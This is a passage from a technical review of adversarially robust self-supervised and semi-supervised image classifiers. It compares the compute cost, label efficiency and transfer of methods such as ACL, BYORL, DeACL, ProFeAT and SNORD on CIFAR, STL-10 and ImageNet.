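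Complete training runs give a more realistic estimate. Suppose every task has 50,000 pictures and training from random weights takes 1,210 passes. Full fine-tuning for 25 epochs with ten attack steps takes 275 passes. A standard linear probe takes at most 25, because it uses no attacks. An adversarial probe takes nearly as much computation as full fine-tuning, because its attack still requires gradients through the whole encoder.

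| Pretraining (original count) | Passes | Tasks needed, standard probe | Tasks needed, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 1,700 | 2 | 2 |
| ProFeAT | 1,800 | 2 | 2 |
| RoCL | 6,000 | 6 | 7 |
| ACL | 12,000 | 11 | 13 |
| BYORL, 40 steps | 82,000 | 70 | 88 |

Counting every view raises the number for DeACL and ProFeAT to three. If TRADES and fine-tuning both need only five attack steps, ACL with full fine-tuning breaks even at 24 tasks instead of 13.

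The threshold is much higher for small tasks, because each one saves less computation. In Addepalli and colleagues' experiments, the Caltech-101 training set has only 2,416 pictures. With full fine-tuning and the same number of epochs, and ignoring differences in picture size, it would take 40 tasks of that size to save as much computation as ProFeAT uses, and 266 to save as much as ACL uses. For tasks this small, better accuracy is a stronger reason to pretrain than saving computation.

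The calculation also assumes that an adapted encoder is as good as a network trained for the task, but frozen encoders are often worse on new datasets. Xu and colleagues pretrained a WideResNet-28-10 with ACL on ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and adapted it to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.45% with a standard probe, 31.13% with an adversarial probe and 52.21% after full fine-tuning. The break-even points for full fine-tuning are therefore more reliable.

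A supervised encoder can also be reused across many tasks, so a developer who has already trained a model with TRADES on one labelled dataset can reuse its encoder without any pretraining. Label-free pretraining is then worth the extra computation only if it transfers better or avoids the need for labels.

### Cheaper pretraining

The easiest way to shorten ProFeAT's training is to use a teacher that someone else has already trained. This removes the teacher's 1,000 passes from the original count and leaves 800, fewer than TRADES takes with ten steps. It requires a public encoder suited to the images.

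Weakening the training attack saves less computation. Addepalli and colleagues reduced the attack from five steps to two on CIFAR-100, with WideResNet-34-10. ProFeAT's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 26.89% to 26.23%, and TRADES's from 25.77% to 23.99%. ProFeAT loses less accuracy, but its total computation drops only from 1,800 passes to 1,500, because the teacher accounts for most of the passes.

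Xu and colleagues reduce computing cost by training on fewer images. Their method, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), first trains on the whole dataset for 100 epochs. Every 20 epochs after that, it selects a small share of the images (the coreset) and trains only on those. It needs no labels because it measures robustness by how far attacks move the network's output on a small unlabelled validation set.

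RCS chooses whole batches of pictures. It scores each batch $B$ by the product $g_U^\top g_B$, where $g_U$ is the gradient of that measure on the validation set and $g_B$ is the gradient of the contrastive loss on the batch. A high score means a training step on the batch should also make the outputs more stable. If $g_U$ is (1, 2), a batch with gradient (2, 1) scores 4 and one with gradient (3, −1) scores 1, so RCS takes the first. It then makes a trial update, recalculates $g_U$ and picks the next batch. To save time, it uses only the projection head's gradients and attacks with three steps instead of five.

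Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far this step-by-step selection can fall short of the best possible coreset. The bound is loose because it grows with the number of selected pictures, so the experiments are better evidence. The table gives results for ACL with ResNet-18 and a standard probe on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives hours of pretraining, then AutoAttack accuracy in per cent.

| Share of pictures after the first 100 epochs | Chosen by RCS | Chosen at random |
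|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.6 / 32.49 | 6.5 / 22.96 |
| 10% | 9.3 / 34.30 | 8.3 / 27.19 |
| 20% | 13.0 / 37.21 | 11.8 / 29.87 |
| 100% | 42.8 / 39.19 | 42.8 / 39.19 |

With a fifth of the images, ACL trains more than three times as fast as with all of them, but its robust accuracy falls by two points. Training on the whole dataset for the first 300 epochs instead of 100 reduces the drop to 0.2 points, but training then takes 19.6 hours. DynACL loses only 0.7 points with a fifth of the images. Even with 5% of the images, ACL takes longer than TRADES on the full dataset, because ACL's first 100 epochs use the whole dataset and take over four hours.

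RCS made it possible to run ACL on ImageNet, which the team had considered unmanageable. They estimated that ACL on all the images would take 650 hours on four graphics cards, while ACL with RCS, using 5% of the images, took 112 hours. Contrastive pretraining without attacks took 147 hours and led to 49.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning, compared with 52.21% for ACL with RCS.

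RCS also speeds up supervised training. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, TRADES took 161 minutes instead of 332, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 54.35% to 51.84%. ACL still takes almost five times as long as TRADES when both use RCS this way.

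## Frozen encoders with few labels

In most of the comparisons so far, the final classifier was trained with every label in the training set, so even methods that trained the encoder without labels used as many labels as TRADES. To test whether fewer would be enough, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained BYORL encoders without labels, froze them, and trained linear classifiers on top with between 1% and 100% of the labels.

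### CIFAR-10 with 500 labels

Gowal and colleagues used 1% of CIFAR-10's labels, or 500 pictures. They drew these at random without balancing the classes, so each class had about 50. They pretrained one encoder, a 34-layer residual network with layers twice the usual width, on CIFAR-10 alone. They pretrained another, with layers four times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. They then trained an adversarial linear probe on each encoder and tested it with two versions of AutoPGD, a multi-targeted attack and Square Attack. Together, these attacks are about as strong as AutoAttack.

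The comparison method was UAT-FT, the version of robust self-training with fixed pseudo-labels. It used the same training images and networks. When all the images are labeled and no extra images are added, UAT-FT is ordinary supervised adversarial training.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255.

| Training pictures | BYORL with 500 labels | Best published result at the time, with all labels |
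|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 65.43 | 69.24 |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra | 75.50 | 72.91 |

With the extra pictures, BYORL beat the best full-label result using a hundredth of the labels. But it relied on more than those 500 labels. Gowal and colleagues held back another 1,024 labelled pictures to decide when to stop training each classifier, though BYORL's linear classifiers hardly overfitted and would probably have done nearly as well without this check. Carmon and colleagues had also selected the extra pictures using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels, which affects the 75.50% result but not the 65.43% one. UAT-FT also benefited from this selection, so the comparison between the two methods is still fair.

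Under ℓ∞ attacks with the usual budget of 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as UAT-FT when labels were scarce, but a few points less accurate when they were plentiful. Across all the CIFAR-10 experiments, BYORL with 500 labels matched or beat UAT-FT with 5,000 to 10,000, a 10- to 20-fold reduction in labels. However, UAT-FT is a weak baseline with so few labels, because a classifier trained on 500 images assigns poor pseudo-labels.

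Gradient masking probably doesn't explain BYORL's scores. Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss around four test images for each of two BYORL models and found it generally smooth. That is a small sample, but the test attack also included Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

### Why more labels soon stop helping

Under both kinds of attack, BYORL reached its best robust accuracy with 5% of the labels, or 2,500 pictures. Gowal and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The likely reason is that the labels train only the final layer. The robust error with $n$ labels has two parts:

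$$E_n = E_{\text{enc}} + \Delta_n.$$

$E_{\text{enc}}$ is the error of the best possible linear classifier on the frozen encoder, and $\Delta_n$ is the additional error from having only $n$ labels to find that classifier. More labels can reduce $\Delta_n$ but not $E_{\text{enc}}$.

In the ℓ2 results with extra images, robust accuracy was 75.50% with 500 labels and 77.61% with all 50,000, so the error fell from 24.5% to 22.4%. More than nine-tenths of the error remained after a hundredfold increase in labels. If $\Delta_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$, the two usual rates in learning theory, going from 2,500 labels to 50,000 would add only about 0.4 to 0.8 points, which would look flat on a graph.

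BYORL falls behind when labels are plentiful for the same reason. UAT-FT trains the whole network on the labels, so more labels can also improve its features.

More pictures, by contrast, can lower $E_{\text{enc}}$. With 500 labels, the larger encoder trained on extra pictures had robust accuracy 10 points higher than the smaller one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Network width can't explain this by itself, because in tests on CIFAR-10 alone under ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy was 43.24% at twice the usual width and 43.19% at four times. For BYORL, half a million unlabelled pictures raised robust accuracy about five times as much as 49,500 additional labels did.

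DeACL and ProFeAT would probably do better than BYORL with 500 labels, because their encoders have lower error. On CIFAR-10, with all labels and no extra images, BYORL reached 43.64% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while DeACL and ProFeAT scored between 45% and 48% with the smaller ResNet-18. The 500-label comparison is still a prediction, because those probes used nearly the full training set.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-100

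For ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, with layers four times the usual width, for 300 epochs, then added an adversarial linear probe. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, and accuracies are percentages. The last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy.

| Share of labels | Labels per class | Clean | Robust | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 13 | 47.07 | 31.57 | 67% |
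| 10% | about 128 | 62.39 | 41.58 | 67% |
| 100% | about 1,280 | 65.14 | 45.44 | 70% |

With 1% of the labels, the classifier classifies far fewer clean images correctly, but attacks overturn about the same share of its correct answers as with more labels. In TRADES's terms, a shortage of labels mainly adds natural error. This fits the theory that a model needs labels to learn which class is which, but not to learn stability under attack.

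Robust accuracy levels off at a higher percentage of labels on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but not at a higher number of labels per class. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the labels is 250 images per class, about twice as many as 10% provides on ImageNet. It is therefore unsurprising that robust accuracy on ImageNet still rises by almost four points between 10% and 100% of the labels.

Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255, robust accuracy on ImageNet was 51.00%, 61.90% and 65.48% for the same three shares of labels, only about four points below clean accuracy in each case. An attack with this budget is much milder on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because the same total change is spread over many more pixels.

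The supervised comparisons on ImageNet are less exact. Gowal and colleagues quote 39.7% robust accuracy for ordinary adversarial training with all the labels, measured with 100 steps of PGD from one starting point. BYORL reached 41.58% with a tenth of the labels, and they tested it with two versions of AutoPGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts. That is a stronger attack, so the choice of attack can't explain BYORL's lead, but its very wide network may have contributed.

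The best supervised result quoted is 47.00%, from a 2019 paper. That is 1.6 points above BYORL with all the labels, but again the attacks differ, and a common attack might change the gap. With 1% of the labels, the only supervised result quoted is for a network trained without attacks, which classified 25.4% of clean pictures correctly, and BYORL did better than that even under attack. However, the supervised network did not use the other 99% of the pictures, so this comparison shows the value of unlabelled pictures more than the value of BYORL in particular.

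Under ℓ∞ attacks, the pattern on CIFAR-100 was much the same as on CIFAR-10, although Gowal and colleagues had expected BYORL to beat UAT-FT by a wider margin because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. They suggest that matching two strongly distorted views of a picture may be too difficult when the attack is also hard to resist, and that the pretraining task should be changed. Weaker colour distortion helped by only 0.34 points on CIFAR-10, so the strength of the colour distortion would explain little of the disappointing result. DynACL gained much more by weakening both cropping and colour distortion.

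### Moving the encoder to new datasets

A frozen encoder would save the most labels if developers could reuse it on tasks that have few labelled images. Gowal and colleagues took BYORL and UAT-FT encoders trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained adversarial linear probes on STL-10, with its images shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10's, and on CIFAR-100. The table gives robust accuracy (%) with three shares of the new dataset's labels, at the same budgets as on CIFAR-10.

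| Encoder and attack | STL-10, 1% | 10% | 100% | CIFAR-100, 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYORL, ℓ2 | 33.85 | 53.23 | 57.88 | 10.09 | 22.51 | 28.24 |
| UAT-FT, ℓ2 | 37.71 | 42.16 | 53.23 | 3.68 | 10.80 | 14.43 |
| BYORL, ℓ∞ | 24.18 | 36.30 | 37.28 | 5.28 | 10.12 | 14.82 |
| UAT-FT, ℓ∞ | 23.47 | 36.52 | 37.79 | 2.18 | 4.88 | 7.21 |

On CIFAR-100, BYORL is two to three times as accurate as UAT-FT in every column. On STL-10, UAT-FT leads by almost four points under ℓ2 attacks with 1% of the labels, and the two methods are about level under ℓ∞ attacks. It is uncertain which method is ahead on the last ℓ∞ result for STL-10, because another table in the same paper lists 37.79% for BYORL, the figure listed here for UAT-FT.

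Class overlap probably explains the difference between the two datasets. Nine of STL-10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. UAT-FT has already learned to separate those classes, so its features suit the new task even with only about five labelled pictures per class. CIFAR-100's classes are different, so features tuned to CIFAR-10 are less useful there. If so, label-free training would have its largest advantage when the new task is unlike the one used for supervised training.

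BYORL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still low even with all the labels, at 14.82%. Gowal and colleagues saw far higher robust accuracy from networks trained on CIFAR-100 directly. BYORL's ℓ∞ accuracy also keeps rising with more labels, increasing by nearly half from 10% of the labels to 100%.

Addepalli and colleagues ran a similar test with standard linear probes on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, with the pretraining dataset in the column heading.

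| Encoder | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 22.26 | 19.54 | 30.49 | 11.26 |
| DeACL | 30.71 | 16.25 | 28.43 | 13.49 |
| ProFeAT | 30.95 | 20.55 | 31.65 | 19.46 |

ProFeAT is the most robust in every column. It leads the supervised encoder by more than eight points in two columns and about one point in the other two. One of the large leads is over the WideResNet from CIFAR-100, which is oddly weak.

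For the label-free methods, the choice of pretraining images matters more than the choice between DeACL and ProFeAT. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 lowers their STL-10 scores by 10 to 15 points. They used no labels from either dataset, so the difference must come from the images. CIFAR-10 images show mostly the same kinds of object as STL-10 images, unlike most CIFAR-100 images.

### Robustness that fails to transfer

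In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether larger encoders trained on more varied pictures transfer better. They took DINO, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels, fine-tuned it on ImageNet with DeACL's loss, froze it, and trained standard linear probes on three other datasets. PGD here takes 20 steps and attacks the finished classifier. EmbedAttack does not use the classifier and tries to move the feature vector as far as possible. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on clean pictures, under EmbedAttack and under PGD.

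| Dataset | Ordinary DINO | DINO with DeACL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94 / 1 / 0 | 91 / 73 / 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76 / 0 / 0 | 72 / 55 / 3 |
| STL-10 | 98 / 0 / 0 | 97 / 83 / 23 |

DeACL made the encoder resist EmbedAttack but gave almost no protection against PGD on the CIFAR datasets. Both results can hold because the largest shift in the features isn't necessarily the one that changes the answer, as in the cat-and-dog example. This is also a reason to be cautious about ZePAD, because Lei and colleagues tested it with attacks that, like EmbedAttack, ignore the final classifier.

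Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets. The original DeACL experiments had used CIFAR-10 for pretraining, adversarial training and testing. STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, is the only dataset on which DeACL helped noticeably against PGD. However, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder with a budget of 4/255 and attacked it with 8/255, which probably lowered all three PGD scores. They also used no weight decay, and DeACL had lost about ten points in earlier tests when weight decay was close to zero. Both choices were the same for STL-10 and CIFAR-10, so they can't explain why STL-10 did better, but they make the low scores weak evidence against DeACL in general.

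The DeACL encoder did no better on tasks other than classification. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, Kowalczuk and colleagues scored the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. On three datasets, an attack designed for segmentation reduced the encoder's scores from 0.24–0.51 to 0.01–0.03. In depth estimation, an attack raised its typical error from 0.68 to 1.71, and that of ordinary DINO from 0.61 to 1.79.

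Supervised encoders can fail in the same way. Nern and colleagues took two robust supervised encoders from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, and trained linear probes on new datasets, including Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of landscapes and buildings). For each new dataset, they measured the average feature shift that appears in their bound, which they call the adversarial sensitivity score.

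| Encoder | New dataset | Sensitivity | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 |

On the encoders' own pretraining images, the sensitivity scores were 1.0 for CIFAR-100 and 1.27 for ImageNet. Robustness transferred well where the score stayed close to that level and collapsed where it rose more than tenfold. The ImageNet encoder's clean accuracy did not reveal the collapse, because it was high on all three datasets. A large rise in the score indicates the problem and can be measured without labels. The score is less reliable for smaller differences. The CIFAR-100 encoder's score was twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on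 Intel Image, but its robustness was about the same on both.

Enlarging small pictures to ImageNet's size probably contributes to these failures, since the enlarged pictures have little of the fine detail that the encoder learned from. Nern and colleagues tried other ways of scaling the pictures and still found a large shift. Theory also suggests that the new pictures need to resemble those the encoder was trained on. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves that a linear classifier trained on clean data can inherit an encoder's robustness, but the proof assumes that both datasets are built from the same basic patterns, possibly in new combinations and with different labels.

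Vulnerability is more predictable for encoders without adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacks tailored to each picture reduced MoCo v3's accuracy by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% with linear probes on other datasets. Universal attacks, which add the same change to every picture, reduced it by 36% and 43%. The study recommends choosing encoders by their robustness on ImageNet. Results from Nern and colleagues suggest this is risky for adversarially trained encoders, which are much more robust to begin with and so can lose more.

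### Freezing or fine-tuning when labels are few

Fine-tuning millions of weights with very few labels may lead to overfitting. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) supports this for ordinary accuracy. With 1% of the labels, a linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-50 often beat fine-tuning the whole network, and the fine-tuned networks' results varied more. The comparison did not include adversarial attacks, which can change which method performs better.

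*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares frozen and fine-tuned encoders on six small datasets, including Caltech-101 and collections of flowers, cars and aircraft. It adapts 40 pretrained networks with adversarial training in three ways: a linear probe for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs and full fine-tuning for 50. The tests include clean images, three kinds of AutoAttack and common corruptions such as blur and noise. Averaged over all of them, the best network reached about 66% accuracy with 50 epochs of fine-tuning, 43% with a linear probe and 41% with 5 epochs of fine-tuning. A small dataset alone is therefore not a good reason to freeze the encoder if the developer has the resources for the longer fine-tuning.

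Robust pretraining mattered most when adaptation was limited. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places with a linear probe and again with 5 epochs of fine-tuning, but the best of them ranked only ninth after 50 epochs. All five robust networks in the benchmark were pretrained with ImageNet labels, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a robust encoder trained without labels would do as well.

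Nern and colleagues found that whether to freeze or fine-tune an encoder also depends on how well it suits the new images. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the whole network reduced the CIFAR-100 encoder's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%, but raised the ImageNet encoder's from 15.8% to 38.4%. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning raised the ImageNet encoder's robust accuracy to 44.5%. They suggest that a high sensitivity score may indicate that an encoder needs fine-tuning.

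Caltech-101 is the closest test of ProFeAT with few labels, because its training set has only 17 to 30 pictures per class. After full fine-tuning, ProFeAT and the TRADES encoder trained on CIFAR-100 were almost equally robust on it. But the TRADES encoder needed CIFAR-100's 50,000 labels as well as the 2,416 from Caltech-101, while ProFeAT used only the 2,416.

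## Pretraining against better pseudo-labels

With a frozen encoder, scarce labels are used only to train the last layer. Robust self-training makes more use of them by pseudo-labelling the unlabelled images. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues added label-free pretraining to this procedure. With 1% of CIFAR-10's labels, their network was almost as robust as with 10%.

The pretrained weights could have helped by giving the final network a robust starting point, by making the pseudo-labels more accurate, or both. Later experiments suggest that accurate pseudo-labels are enough to achieve most of the gain, and that a method without adversarial pretraining can produce them.

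### ACL's three steps

ACL's few-label routine goes as follows:

1. Pretrain an encoder with ACL on all the training pictures, without labels.
2. Starting from these weights, train a classifier in the ordinary way on the few labelled pictures, and use it to pseudo-label the others.
3. Go back to ACL's weights and train the whole network adversarially on all the pictures.

Ordinary training in step 2 probably removes the encoder's robustness, but the final network starts from ACL's weights instead.

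Write $\hat x$ for an attacked picture, $q$ for the class probabilities from the step-2 classifier, and $l$ and $u$ for labelled and unlabelled pictures. The loss in step 3 is then

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat x_l, y_l) + (1-\alpha)\,T^2 D(\hat x_l, q_l) + T^2 D(\hat x_u, q_u) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big).$$

The distillation loss $D$ compares the network's probabilities for the attacked picture with those of the step-2 classifier, after a temperature $T$ smooths both. The last term is the stability term from TRADES.

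The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. UAT++ uses no pretraining. The last column is the share of correct pseudo-labels. All figures are percentages.

| Pretraining | 10% of labels | 1% of labels | Correct pseudo-labels (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UAT++) | 70.79 / 50.43 | 41.88 / 30.46 | 37.67 |
| Selfie | 72.16 / 50.37 | 53.54 / 37.75 | 46.75 |
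| ACL | 76.66 / 51.09 | 75.66 / 50.67 | 86.73 |

With 1% of the labels, ACL's robust accuracy is 20 points higher than UAT++'s. It is also higher than the 49.36% that the same team got by training a TRADES network from random weights with every label, though ACL's clean accuracy is four points lower than that network's.

With 10% of the labels, ACL's lead in robust accuracy shrinks to 0.66 points and Selfie has no lead. If robust starting weights had produced most of the 20 points, more of the lead should have remained. Pseudo-label quality is a better explanation, since UAT++ learns its pseudo-labels from the labelled pictures alone and gets nearly two-thirds of them wrong with 1% of the labels. Jiang and colleagues also saw pseudo-label quality as the main bottleneck, but they changed the pseudo-labels and the starting weights together, so their experiment can't separate their effects.

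Luo and colleagues applied the same procedure to DynACL++. Under AutoAttack, it reached 46.95% with 1% of the labels and 48.56% with 10%, while their runs of ACL reached 45.65% and 45.47%. Ten times as many labels did not improve ACL's accuracy, much as BYORL's frozen encoders soon stopped gaining from extra labels. DynACL++ is a less pure case of pretraining than ACL, because its last stage already trains the network adversarially on pseudo-labels from clustering.

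### FixMatch and SNORD

Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) dropped adversarial pretraining and looked for a better pseudo-labeller in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*. Their method, SNORD, takes its pseudo-labels from FixMatch, a 2020 method that trains an ordinary classifier on both labelled and unlabelled images.

For every unlabelled picture, FixMatch makes a weakly altered version $x^w$ and a strongly altered one $x^s$. If the network is confident enough about the weak version, its answer becomes the target for the strong one. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, write the loss as

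$$\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{j:\,\max_c p_c(x_j^w)>\tau} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_j^s),\, \tilde y_j\big),$$

where $\tilde y_j$ is the most probable class for the weak version and $n_\tau$ is the number of pictures that pass the threshold τ. Wu and colleagues set τ to 0.95. A picture whose weak version gets 0.97 for "cat" then counts as a cat, and if the strong version gets only 0.60 for "cat", the loss is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51. A picture whose best class gets 0.90 adds nothing until the network becomes more certain.

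Like SimCLR, FixMatch learns from agreement between altered versions of a picture. SNORD therefore still learns from unlabelled pictures before adversarial training, but it doesn't attack them at this stage. The resulting classifier is not robust before adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) trained one with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. It had 95.08% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

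SNORD makes two changes to the adversarial stage, which otherwise uses the TRADES loss with β = 6. Noise-aware rectification mixes FixMatch's probabilities $p(x)$ with a single class:

$$\hat y = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,y', \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

For a labelled picture, $y'$ is the true class. For an unlabelled one, SNORD samples $y'$ from $p(x)$ instead of taking the most probable class. If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the target is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) when the first class is drawn and (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) when the second is drawn. A wrong pseudo-label can therefore be corrected during training.

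Averaged over many draws, the target equals $p(x)$ for any λ. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss equals the loss with plain soft labels. For unlabelled images, λ therefore affects the randomness of training more than its direction, which may be why results hardly changed for λ between 0.25 and 0.5. Drawing the class at random worked better than always taking the most probable one.

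The other change, online robust distillation, keeps training the FixMatch classifier while the robust network learns from it. On CIFAR-10, the robust network starts training after FixMatch's 128th epoch, and the classifier then trains for five epochs for every epoch of the robust network. The robust network therefore trains on targets from many stages of the classifier's training, computed on slightly different crops and flips.

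### Results on three datasets

Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on nine-tenths of the usual training set, so 0.1% of CIFAR-10's labels covers about 45 images and 1% covers 450. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | 0.1% of labels | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 24.87 / 11.25 | 31.79 / 17.93 | 49.75 / 27.16 | 76.34 / 46.11 |
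| ACL | 48.02 / 31.04 | 68.38 / 41.89 | 75.45 / 46.18 | 76.37 / 47.14 |
| DynACL++ | 64.34 / 44.27 | 70.34 / 44.46 | 76.77 / 46.95 | 78.34 / 48.56 |
| SNORD | 71.71 / 47.12 | 76.83 / 49.74 | 80.60 / 49.47 | 82.73 / 49.14 |

SNORD leads in every comparison. Under AutoAttack, it beats DynACL++ by up to five points, but by only 0.6 points with 10% of the labels. Its robust accuracy is already at its highest with nine labelled images per class. More labels raise its clean accuracy by six points but don't improve its robust accuracy, so a larger share of the images it classifies correctly when clean are misclassified under attack.

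CIFAR-100 is harder on the pseudo-labeller. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

| Method | 1% of labels | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 16.51 | 17.70 | 21.90 | 22.33 |
| DynACL++ | 18.43 | 18.48 | 21.89 | 23.79 |
| SNORD | 19.00 | 22.46 | 23.42 | 23.94 |

With 1% of the labels, or four to five pictures per class, SNORD is barely ahead of DynACL++. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the large share of wrong labels from FixMatch. SNORD's lead is clearest at 2%, where FixMatch has improved and DynACL++ hasn't, and has almost disappeared by 10%. UAT++ stays below 20% even with 10% of the labels.

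On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, SNORD reached 15.26% accuracy under AutoAttack with 10% of the labels and 16.70% with 20%, compared with 9.26% and 9.88% for UAT++. With all the labels, TRADES reached 17.35% and ADR, a stronger supervised method, reached 19.46%. The comparison did not include ACL or DynACL++, so it provides no evidence about adversarial pretraining on a larger dataset.

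### Separating the labels from the starting weights

SNORD's ablations come closer than ACL's experiments to separating the two explanations. This table lists the relevant AutoAttack results. "Few-label classifier" means an ordinary classifier trained only on the labelled pictures.

| Starting weights | Source of pseudo-labels | SNORD's two changes | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-100, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
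| Random | Few-label classifier | no | 31.68 | 14.47 |
| Random | FixMatch | no | 48.72 | 22.78 |
| DynACL++ | DynACL++ | no | 46.95 | 21.89 |
| Random | FixMatch | yes | 49.47 | 23.42 |
| DynACL++ | DynACL++ | yes | 48.45 | 22.20 |
| DynACL++ | FixMatch | yes | 50.37 | 23.19 |

Changing only the pseudo-labeller adds 17 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100. With this change alone, a model trained from random weights overtakes DynACL++. SNORD's own two changes together add 0.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on CIFAR-100, and online distillation alone lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.38 points. Most of SNORD's gain therefore comes from using FixMatch as the pseudo-labeller.

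Robust starting weights still help a little when the pseudo-labels are good. With FixMatch's pseudo-labels and SNORD's changes, starting from DynACL++ instead of random weights raises AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.47% to 50.37%, but lowers it on CIFAR-100 by 0.23 points. Wu and colleagues link the difference to pseudo-label quality, since more than 40% of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100 are wrong when 5% of the true labels are available. The pretrained network trained for only 30 epochs in this last stage, while SNORD trained for 200, so a longer run might change either result.

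Giving the pretrained network FixMatch's labels instead of its own adds 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. By this measure, better labels help more than better starting weights on both datasets. The difference is much smaller than one would expect from the 17 points, because DynACL++ already produces decent labels.

The comparison lacks a network that starts from random weights but learns from ACL's pseudo-labels. If such a network came close to 46%, starting from ACL's robust weights would matter little with 1% of the labels. Another useful test would replace ACL with ordinary SimCLR in step 2 of the routine, since the pseudo-labeller never faces an attack and may not benefit from attacks during pretraining. ACL's large gain over UAT++ is good evidence for contrastive pretraining when labels are scarce, but weaker evidence that the pretraining must be adversarial.

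### Weaknesses in the comparison

UAT++ has no public code, so Wu and colleagues wrote their own version. Under PGD it reached 30.74% with 1% of CIFAR-10's labels and 49.57% with 10%, close to the 30.46% and 50.43% that Jiang and colleagues reported. For ACL and DynACL++, Wu and colleagues used the released code and reported the better of the published and reproduced results, which slightly favours the baselines. A poor reimplementation therefore seems unlikely to explain SNORD's lead on CIFAR-10.

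They ran each setting once. Two runs of SNORD with different seeds differed by 0.04 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on CIFAR-100. Two runs are too few to confirm the smallest differences, such as the 0.15-point lead over DynACL++ on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels. Results with the fewest labels probably vary more, because they depend on which few images have labels.

The label counts are also too low because they leave out the labels used to choose the best version of each network. Wu and colleagues made that choice using the tenth of the training set that they had held back, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 labelled pictures. In the 0.2% setting, that is over 50 times the 90 labels the network trained on. Someone with only those 90 labels couldn't have done this, but could have trained for a fixed number of epochs and perhaps lost little accuracy.

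SNORD doesn't save computing time over pretraining. On the CIFAR datasets it took about 32 hours in total, while ACL and DynACL++ took about 30 hours for pretraining and another two or three for fine-tuning. The other methods used full precision, but SNORD ran in mixed precision, which speeds up training by using shorter numbers for much of the arithmetic. At equal precision, SNORD would probably have been the slowest.

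All of SNORD's results come from ResNet-18, but Yang and colleagues had already found that FixMatch helped with WideResNet-28-5. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, a FixMatch pseudo-labeller raised the AutoAttack accuracy of robust self-training from 46.69% to 49.32% and that of UAT++ from 46.53% to 48.46%. Gains of this size are plausible because 4,000 labels are enough to train a fair classifier without FixMatch.

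### Methods built on better pseudo-labels

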